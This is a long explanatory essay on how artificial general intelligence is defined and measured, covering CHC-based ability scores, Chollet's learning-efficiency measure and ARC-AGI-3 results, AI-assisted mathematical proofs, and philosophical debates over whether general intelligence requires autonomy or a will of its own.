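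| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Pocket calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 0 |
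| Speed | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 2 |

GPT-5's profile is very uneven. It scored 29 of a possible 30 points (97%) in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of 70 (40%) in the other seven abilities. Its largest gains over GPT-4 were in reasoning (7 points), mathematics (6) and hearing (6). Its scores for speed and both kinds of long-term memory did not change.

A calculator gets one point for evaluating sums with numbers of up to five digits and another for doing them quickly. The second point is generous, since one of the example tasks is sorting five numbers, which a basic calculator can't do. It gets nothing for word problems, because a person has to work out which calculation to enter. One example task for long-term storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, is remembering a phone number for two days. A calculator with a memory key could do this, but it would get no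 credit because the same item also includes limericks and short proofs.

Calculation is therefore only a small part of general intelligence in this framework, and calculating a million times faster than a person adds no points. The same cap applies to much harder mathematics, so even with its new proof, the system behind the text box could get no more than the 10 points that GPT-5 already had. Recall counts for more, since general knowledge and the two kinds of long-term memory are together worth 30 points, three times as many as reasoning.

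*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also bases its scheme on CHC theory, but it leaves memory and speed out of its generality score and covers them in a separate comparison of performance. CHC theory lists human abilities but doesn't specify which of them a machine needs to count as general.

### What has changed since GPT-5

These scores are out of date, and newer ones on the same scale are hard to find. In August 2026 the project's own website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The research group Epoch AI has rated newer models on a general capability index, where GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025 scores 155 and Claude Fable 5 from June 2026 scores 162. The index has no score that marks AGI, and its points cannot be converted into the percentages in the table.

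A new score would depend mainly on memory, vision, hearing and speed, because only one point remains to be gained in the three school-like abilities. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 in a harness to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. He also guessed that 100% would not be enough for AGI, since some missing abilities are hard to test.

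It is unclear whether notes stored by the harness count as an agent's memory. Many agents keep notes in files and read them at the start of the next session. Hendrycks and colleagues require examiners to switch off external tools for the long-term memory tests, and they call it a "contortion" when a model uses a huge working memory or a search engine to make up for poor long-term memory. They would accept an added module that changes the model's weights as it learns. An agent that remembers everything through its notes could score zero for storage if the notes file counts as an external tool, but could gain up to 10 points with the same model if the file counts as part of the system.

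### How much one zero should matter

Adding up the ten scores lets a strength make up for a weakness, which Hendrycks and colleagues admit can mislead. A machine with perfect scores for nine abilities and zero for long-term storage would get 90% despite having a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

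average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. For example, two abilities with scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18, while two scores of 50 give 50 in all three cases.

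GPT-5 scores zero for long-term storage, so its geometric mean is zero, however good its other scores are. Fourati reports 16% instead, because the calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. The 16% has little meaning, since it depends on the size of that number. Making the number ten times smaller would cut the result to about 13%, and replacing each zero with 1% would raise it to about 39%.

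Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati reports GPT-5's plain average as 58%, one point higher than in the original. The machine with nine perfect scores and amnesia would score a little under 40% on the preferred measure. Fourati finds the lower numbers more believable, partly because 24% is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult puzzle benchmark. This is weak support, because percentages on different scales can be close by coincidence.

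The stricter averages also exaggerate small changes. Fourati considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for long-term storage and the same as GPT-5 for everything else. Its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, but its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 54%. These averages give strange results for people too. Someone who has never heard a sound might score zero for auditory processing, and would then have a geometric mean of zero despite a first-class mind in every other respect.

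Each of these averages reaches 100% only when all ten scores do, so the choice between them does not affect when a machine would count as AGI under this definition. It does greatly affect how far away AGI seems. One average put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, another put it about a quarter of the way, and a third put it at zero.

### Where goals and judgement would fit

The ten abilities don't include will or wisdom. Planning is worth one point, and an example task is to fit three European cities into a 14-day trip with direct flights and a meeting on certain dates. The examiner chooses the cities, and the machine gets no credit for having goals of its own or for asking whether the trip is a good idea. "Self-Sustaining AI" has a separate entry, so a machine could qualify as AGI without being able to look after itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out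 that the definition leaves out autonomous agency but doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses the CHC abilities to measure what a system can think and a separate scale to measure what it can reliably do in the world, including using tools and revising itself. The second scale measures autonomy rather than will.

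A few items come close to testing wisdom. The two points for common sense include a test of everyday morality, with questions such as whether people would be angry at someone who burned children for fun. Another item gives the machine 60 seconds to list ways of getting a reluctant child to go to school, and the examiner judges how many ideas there are and how original they are. The task doesn't cover which idea to try first or why the child is reluctant, which a wise parent would also want to know.

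*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has a somewhat different list. Its ten faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Legg is one of the researchers. Unlike his formula with Hutter, the framework compares a system with people on each faculty and does not produce a single number.

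DeepMind's framework treats metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking, as a full faculty. It includes judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing mistakes and choosing how to study. The closest item in the list by Hendrycks and colleagues is the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which a model could earn by storing more facts without getting better at detecting gaps in its knowledge. DeepMind's framework puts arithmetic under reasoning. It doesn't count speed as a faculty, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues still want examiners to measure it.

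They also treat tools differently, and would test a whole system with its built-in tools. They admit that this is like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator, so they would give the people in the comparison group the same tools. The group should be a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and a system's score for a faculty is the percentage of the group that it beats.

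One important result would be a system above the human median in all ten faculties. Few people would meet this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would meet it, since each person has a one-half chance of being above the median in each faculty. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the share would be one in eleven. A machine could fail this test and still have a more even set of abilities than most people.

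DeepMind's framework comes slightly closer to covering will than the CHC battery does, because its executive functions include the ability to set and maintain goals. But it measures whether a system can set a goal that organises its actions, and a system could do this well on request without having any lasting goals of its own. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's tendencies, including its willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values, as a separate subject for testing, outside the ten faculties.

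The framework was published in March 2026 without scores for actual models, and its example profiles are imaginary. Existing tests had large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

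## Intelligence as efficient learning, and why stored skill may not count

Psychometric tests measure a machine's skill at the time of the test, regardless of how it acquired that skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns instead. He argued that a developer with enough data, or enough time to write the answers into the program, can give a machine almost any level of skill, and that skill gained this way is little evidence of how the machine would cope with something new. On this view, a machine can be excellent at arithmetic and recall without being intelligent at all.

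### How developers can buy skill

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, researchers found that they had learned how to build a chess machine but very little about the mind. In the 1970s, many people had thought that playing chess well required the whole range of human reasoning. Chollet explains that skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in people because nobody is born knowing chess. A person who plays it well must have learned it, and the same ability to learn would serve for many other things. Chess skill is not good evidence of intelligence in a machine, because a machine can reach the same level by a method that works only for chess.

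One such route is built-in knowledge. An engineer can write a chatbot by specifying an answer to every expected question, but nobody would call the chatbot intelligent, because the engineer did the thinking. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper on which a mathematician writes a proof. He uses the same point to answer the complaint that critics stop calling a feat intelligent once a computer can do it. In his view, the feat did take intelligence, but the researchers supplied it.

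Developers can also give a program skill by supplying it with large amounts of data. Suppose a program stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each paired with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the move. With enough examples it could master the game, but it would fail in any situation unlike those it had stored. Chollet thought that the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. He pointed to OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its release to the public, players well below championship level had found strategies that reliably beat it.

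### Scope, priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of priors, experience and generalisation difficulty.

The scope is the set of tasks used to compare systems, each with a value attached. Legg and Hutter added up performance over every environment that a program can describe, but Chollet thinks no mind is general in that sense. He compares the human mind to a fit human body, which can climb mountains and swim across lakes but is useless on the surface of Venus. People are good at finding the shortest route through a handful of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. A test of human-like intelligence should therefore use tasks that matter to people.

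Priors are the relevant information that a system has before it starts to learn a task. Knowledge of gardening, for example, hardly counts against a learner when the task is chess. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while practising. If the system fails to absorb a lesson, a repeat of that lesson counts as further experience.

Generalisation difficulty is the extent to which a task demands more than the simplest behaviour that worked during practice. It ranges from 0, when that behaviour keeps working, to 1. In Chollet's illustration, a learner labels points on a line as true or false. It practises on −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true), and one of the shortest rules that fit is that positive numbers are true. The rule fails on the next point, −0.1, because the correct label is true.

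Chollet expresses priors, experience and generalisation difficulty as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Leaving out some refinements, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two learners take up a new board game, and the shortest program that plays it well is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 of those bits, such as what a turn is, and their practice games contain another 300. The remaining 500 concern positions that never come up in practice, so the learners have to work those out themselves. The fast learner takes in every practice game the first time. The slow learner takes in nothing until the fourth time through, so its practice counts as 1,200 bits of experience. A third system comes with the whole program installed and doesn't practise. All three end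 up playing equally well, and value times skill is 1 for each.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.4 = 0.36 |
| Installed program | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 1.0 = 0 |

The slow learner scores about a third as much as the fast learner for the same final skill. The installed program scores zero because it had nothing left to learn. A pocket calculator would score zero for arithmetic for the same reason.

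Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real systems, because they depend on the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's weights do. Chollet offered the definition as a guide for research and did not claim it was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

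Chollet's measure of intelligence doesn't require the learner to have a will. He assumes that the learner tries to do well, but he doesn't model why. Whoever applies the measure decides what each task is worth.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell similarly distinguish having capabilities from having intelligence, which they associate with solving problems ever faster and with fewer resources. By that standard, a model that gains abilities only by growing larger does not become more intelligent, because it uses more resources to do more. Chollet's formula counts only information, although he mentions that computing power, time and energy could be added.

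### A table of all the answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose conversational skill is entirely stored. Its programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour. The machine finds one that begins with everything typed so far and types its next line. It could pass for a person, but Block thought it would be about as intelligent as a toaster, because it only looks up stored lines.

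Nobody could build this table. If the human partner speaks 50 times and chooses among 1,000 possible sentences each time, the table needs 10^150 entries, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, considers the size irrelevant, because if a system with no intelligence could in principle give all the right answers, intelligence must be something other than giving them.

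This is a serious problem for definitions based only on behaviour. In Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent is a rule for choosing actions, so a table listing the choices of an excellent learner would score as well as the learner. Chollet's measure gives the table zero because it had all its skill from the start.

The argument is less helpful for judging real machines. A system far too small to hold all the answers must produce some of them in another way, so size matters as evidence. Maudlin replies that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. He is more convincing when he says the origin of an answer is relevant evidence. For example, a glance is usually enough to recognise real fruit in a grocery, but not if the grocery may also sell good imitations.

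### How ARC-AGI-3 tests learning

Chollet has tried to put his definition into practice with a series of tests called ARC-AGI. In the first, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Every puzzle was different, to make memorizing useless. Later models could get around this by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) argues that this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers, its reasoning mentioned the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers, though nobody had told it that this was an ARC puzzle.

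ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the foundation Chollet co-founded, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and anything resembling an existing game. They keep the games used for official scores private and designed them to be unlike the public examples. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished.

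A machine's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline, roughly the median for people who completed the level. The ratio of human to machine actions is squared, so a machine that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 actions scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A machine that completes the first three levels using twice as many actions as the baseline and then gets stuck would score 25% of 6/15, or 10%. The time a machine takes between actions doesn't affect its score.

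The baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, so an ordinary player would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests, but the official prompt gives the model the goal of winning. The model has to work out what winning involves. It doesn't have to decide whether winning is worth pursuing, so the test requires agency but not a will.

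### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports newer results, which the foundation announced on 4 December.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
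| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the level that produced 99.9%, the Standard harness gave 54.8%, so the gap at equal effort is larger than the headline gap, at about 45 points.

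OpenAI had investigated the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

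A person who forgot all her thoughts after each move and had only a notepad to go by would probably play badly too, and few people would blame her intelligence. Chollet's definition explicitly includes memory, since a learner has to change in response to what it finds out. A harness that deletes most of those changes interferes with the process the test is meant to measure. ARC Prize still defends the Standard harness, because the harness treats every company's model alike and provides all the information needed to solve each game. It expects a future AGI to cope with those conditions. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% suggests that a model with good notes can score well.

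Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that Astra's top score relied on special software, or a harness, that rival developers can't use. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all of a company's customers, and rules out only harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. An early experiment shows why. A specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The added skill came from the people who designed the harness, whereas preserved reasoning contains only what the model worked out for itself while playing.

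"Recall" can therefore mean retrieving an answer stored during training, which Chollet doesn't count as intelligence. It can also mean remembering what was found out three moves ago, and a model that couldn't do this could hardly learn anything. The psychometric definition of AGI counts both toward a model's score.

ARC Prize found that Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But it cost much more per game than a human tester. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while the testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed.

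It is also unclear which ability the games measure. ARC Prize concluded from the early harness experiment that perception of the grid was not what limited models' performance, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a paper from November 2026, argues that perception matters more than planning.

The foundation said at the launch, and again after Astra's results, that a perfect score would not prove that a model is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and these games test only a small sample of human skills. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and there is always a definite way to win. Learning to run a restaurant is different, because suppliers and customers change and there is no clear point at which the task is complete. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release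 ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Whether slow learning matters

In a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues rejected the idea that slow learners are less intelligent. In their example, quoted by Daily Nous, a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good a player as someone who reached it in one. Chen and his colleagues judge intelligence by what a system can do across many tasks, but still agree that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence.

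Chollet would agree that the two masters are equally good at chess, since his definition separates skill from intelligence. He and Chen's group disagree about whether intelligence is what someone can do now or how readily they could learn to do something else. If both masters had to take up Go next month, the one who learned chess in a year would probably learn it faster. That wouldn't matter to an employer who only needs a chess player, and Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when doing the task is the only goal. Slow learning also matters less for machines than for people, because a developer can train a model once and copy it thousands of times.

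The philosopher Elisa Freschi objected in the comments on Daily Nous that babies learn language from very little material, which suggests that they recognise patterns, while LLMs rely on sheer quantity. Another commenter, David Duffy, accepted the difference in data but questioned whether it proves that the two kinds of learning have nothing in common. Astra's results give Duffy some support. It learned slowly in training, which required far more text than any child hears, but once trained, it learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.

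Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* for measuring how well and how reliably a model performs across many tasks, instead of trying to measure its intelligence. They found that models with higher scores on the first two ARC tests did not always do better on LMArena, where users choose between models' answers. This is a useful warning for anyone choosing a model for everyday work, but it is weak evidence against Chollet, who was not trying to predict which answers people like. Block's table would also get a perfect score on a measure based on performance alone.

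### Proofs that nobody had written

Recent mathematics is harder to explain for those who regard AI as stored skill, because no model can recall a proof that doesn't exist yet. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* (Port, 2026), an Estonian commentary, reports that this took 88 hours. A few mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as experts. A single agent would have needed about a century of continuous work to match the agents' combined effort.

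The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Anthropic's AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. They worked together for about six weeks. Port says that Alpöge supplied the initial strategy and that the AI later found several surprising and crucial steps. Independent mathematicians and the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that checks proofs, confirmed that the proof was correct.

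These proofs cannot be simple recall, but they could still depend on stored techniques and a very long search. In the spring, ARC Prize had argued that reasoning models do well where they have plenty of knowledge and an exact way to check their answers. Mathematics offers both. After the December results, ARC Prize said AI could work exhaustively through open problems once someone had formalised them. That description fits the 10,000 agents better than the Riemann proof, in which the AI's ideas surprised the mathematician who had set the strategy.

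In Chollet's formula, a new proof has a high generalisation difficulty, but a model trained on much of published mathematics also has large priors. Nobody can calculate whether the ratio between them is high or low. Chollet wrote that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task itself involves acquiring new skills across a broad range. Research mathematics nearly meets this condition, because the hardest problems usually require new methods, but they all lie within one subject. A proof from the system behind the text box would therefore be good evidence that it can learn new mathematics, and much weaker evidence that it could learn to run a restaurant.

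AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that the Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra, so one cannot simply combine the proof with Astra's scores on the ARC games as evidence about a single system.

Solving a problem also differs from understanding it. The two usually went together when people wrote all the proofs, because someone who proved a hard theorem usually gained ideas that others could use. Chollet similarly argues that skill at chess, which is good evidence of intelligence in people, may be poor evidence of it in machines.

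Even if a model understands its proof, mathematicians may gain little from it unless they can follow it too. An Hye-min (2026), reporting for the Korean broadcaster SBS, describes some mathematicians who refuse to use AI in their research, to protest AI companies' race to solve famous problems, and others who need AI's help to understand the enormous proofs it has produced. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis originally ran to 17.4 million lines. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, Anthropic has used its model Claude to cut it to 76,000.

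A shorter proof is easier for people to study, and finding one is a kind of efficiency. But shortening the proof is only modest evidence that Claude understands it, because much of the cutting may have been routine tidying. Using an idea from the proof to solve a different problem would be much better evidence, and mathematicians expect this of a colleague who has understood an argument.

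## The view that AGI must direct itself

The official prompt for ARC-AGI-3 instructs the machine to win, and the agents in Legg and Hutter's formula get their rewards from outside. Some writers think a machine that always takes its aims from someone else isn't generally intelligent, however quickly it learns. They disagree about how much self-direction is enough, and much of the argument depends on which degree a writer has in mind.

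### From thermostats to Frankfurt's addict

A thermostat shows the weakest degree of self-direction because it reacts to feedback. It turns the heating on, measures the temperature and turns the heating off again. A driverless taxi does more, because it pursues a goal that someone has given it. The passenger names the destination and the car works out the route. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that such taxis would hardly be practical if riders had to specify every action.

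A robot vacuum cleaner can also work unattended. In Chai and Railton's example, it learns a map of the room by moving around, starts up from time to time to check for dust, and switches itself on or off as the dust level changes. But it cleans only because somebody bought it for that purpose. A retired accountant who takes up beekeeping goes further, because she set that goal herself.

People can also judge their own desires. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants to be free of that desire. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", who follows whichever desire is strongest without caring which it is. For Frankfurt, caring which desire one acts on is what makes someone a person. But he allowed that a wanton could reason well about how to get what he wanted, so he did not make this kind of caring a condition of intelligence.

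These degrees can be roughly ordered from lowest to highest: reacting to feedback, pursuing a given goal, working unattended, setting one's own goals, and endorsing or rejecting one's own desires. The beekeeper is the first in this order to have a will. The order is a simplification, because a dishwasher can run unattended while choosing almost nothing. For this reason, Chai and Railton describe each agent by a profile of seven capacities rather than a single scale: representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it still counts as an agent with limited capacities because it can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef.

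### Autonomy, persistence and the framing of problems

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence. On this reading, full AGI would combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people. The essay's chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* also describes weaker grades. "Weak" AGI performs tasks at about the average human level, and "partial" AGI performs most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy. Full AGI needs no help or oversight and could run a company.

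Aguirre defines autonomy as independence of action, which means working unattended. An AI could work this way in a company while the owners still decided what the company was for. Aguirre also predicts that superhuman general-purpose AI would by its nature have goals and agency exceeding our own, but this is not part of his definition.

The definition has a political purpose. Aguirre wants governments to prevent anyone from combining the three properties, because the combination would allow machines to replace people altogether. He thinks society can get most of the benefits from "Tool AI", which may be extremely capable as long as it avoids the full combination. This is a good reason to have a word for the combination, but it doesn't show that a machine without autonomy is less intelligent. Aguirre himself lists intelligence and autonomy as separate properties.

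In early 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that LLMs fall short of the original standards for AGI, which they say include autonomous goal-directed behaviour. They wrote that LLMs lack persistent goals, struggle with long-horizon reasoning, and depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate results and correct mistakes.

A goal can persist without being one's own. A night watchman may guard the same warehouse for thirty years because his employer asked him to. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also write of "self-directed competence", which suggests more than persistence, but they don't explain whether a machine would have to choose its goals or only keep them.

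Their history of the term only partly supports their view. Goertzel and Pennachin required self-direction, but two definitions cited in that history, one by Legg and Hutter and one by Hendrycks and colleagues, did not.

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues for a more precise requirement, that a general intelligence handle the whole process from conceiving and specifying a problem to finding and checking a solution. He notes that people do most of this work before an AI model starts on a problem. He lists 17 human contributions, including the training data, the number of layers in the network, the prompt and the choice of problem. The only machine contribution he lists is the adjustment of the model's weights.

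Much of the longer list would also count against people, who don't choose the layout of their brains, their first language or the books at their primary school. The items that matter most are choosing a problem and giving it a useful structure. One of Roitblat's examples is flooding in Venice. Engineers could raise the city, put barriers at the entrance to the lagoon, or treat the flooding as part of a larger problem about carbon in the atmosphere. Somebody has to decide which of these problems to work on before anyone can calculate anything.

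A consulting engineer could make that decision well without caring much about Venice. She would set working goals, the intermediate aims that make a vague request specific enough to act on, but the city would still supply the lasting goal of staying dry. Roitblat's condition therefore requires more than pursuing a goal that someone has already defined, but it doesn't require a will.

### Agency as self-maintenance

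Biological accounts of agency begin with the question of what makes a goal belong to the system that pursues it. *OpenLife* (2026) traces this idea from the cybernetics of the 1950s to autopoiesis, the theory that a living thing is an organisation of processes that keeps producing itself. Later "enactivist" writers added that a living thing's activity is good or bad in relation to its own survival.

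According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), the most widely used version sets three conditions. A system must mark itself off from its surroundings, as a bacterium does by building and repairing its own membrane. Its norms must come from its own conditions of existence, just as a shortage of sugar is bad for a bacterium whether or not anyone observes it. It must also regulate its exchanges with the environment, as a bacterium does by swimming towards food instead of drifting.

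Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions to current LLMs and concluded that the models aren't agents. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly argues that an LLM on its own lacks biological autonomy because it doesn't make or maintain its hardware, power supply, training or sensors. The same work adds that artificial agency may still be possible. An AI agent that earned money and paid for its own servers would come closer to maintaining itself, though people would still make the chips.

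These accounts don't fit neatly on the ladder, because a bacterium meets their criteria but a driverless taxi doesn't. This is partly due to a difference in method. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong distinguishes architectural approaches, based on whether a system has the right internal organisation, from behavioural ones, based on whether it acts like an agent. A machine could therefore behave exactly as an agent would and still not count as one on the architectural view.

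Even if only living things are agents, it does not follow that only living things are intelligent, unless only agents can be intelligent. The example of the bacterium would persuade few people of that, since a bacterium is an agent on this account but cannot prove a theorem. The biological view is more convincing as an account of will. Nothing seems to be good or bad for a chatbot in the way that starvation is bad for an animal, so it is doubtful that the chatbot's goals are its own.

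### An oracle that only answers

The best-known argument against requiring self-direction comes from a *Nature* comment in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks claimed that AGI had already arrived. Daily Nous quotes their reply to the objection that LLMs lack agency. They conceded that LLMs don't form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start them. But they compared an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. They argued that such an oracle would be intelligent, so intelligence does not require autonomy.

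In a University of California account of the comment, Johnson explains that the group wanted to separate what intelligence requires from what people happen to have because of evolution. In their view, more autonomy makes AI systems more urgent to govern but not more intelligent. This separation is difficult because, as *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) notes, human intelligence is the only example of general intelligence available to study. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) makes the same separation for goals, treating the ability to create new ones as a human trait. The paper still counts motivation as a requirement for intelligence, so a system would need some goal, though someone else could supply it.

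The psychologist Steven Pinker likewise holds that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He sides with Chen's group on this point, although he doubts that "general intelligence" is a meaningful idea. His distinction has some support from medicine. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients who, after damage to structures deep in the brain, could spend hours doing nothing and said that their minds were empty. They could still do tasks that others gave them, and some had normal scores on intelligence tests. These patients had lost most of their initiative but kept their intelligence. They had developed that intelligence while leading ordinary active lives, so their cases don't show that a mind could acquire it without initiative.

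Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, thought the oracle argument was too hasty. He thought it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in response to novel situations, and pursue those goals adaptively. He also accused the group of shifting from "intelligence" to "general intelligence" when they discussed disembodied aliens and brains in vats. The same objection applies to the oracle. Most people would call it intelligent, but that doesn't show that it has the full range of abilities that makes intelligence general.

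The table shows the least self-direction that each position requires.

| Position | Required for | Least self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chen's group | General intelligence | Answering when asked |
| Legg and Hutter | Intelligence | Pursuing a given goal |
| Aguirre | Full AGI | Working unattended |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | AGI | Keeping a goal over time |
| Roitblat | AGI | Setting working goals |
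| Conner's proposal | General intelligence | Forming new goals in new situations |
| Frankfurt | Being a person | Endorsing or rejecting desires |

Chen's group started from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Working out what to aim for is surely one of those tasks, and an important one. The word "almost" allows some exceptions, but a machine that couldn't form any sensible goal would have a large gap in its abilities.

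But a system can form a goal without adopting it. Suppose a town floods for the first time and the mayor asks the oracle what the town should try to achieve by nightfall. If the oracle replies that the town should evacuate the care home and keep the pumping station running, it has formed new goals in a new situation. It needn't care whether the town achieves them, or do anything further. Conner's objection fails against this oracle, unless he means that it must also adopt the goals. The objection does apply to an oracle that could help only after the mayor had broken the emergency down into well-defined questions.

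The system behind the text box would have needed many working goals to find a proof for the mathematician's problem by evening. When she asked it to rank ten open problems, it did no better than chance, so waiting to be asked doesn't explain that failure.

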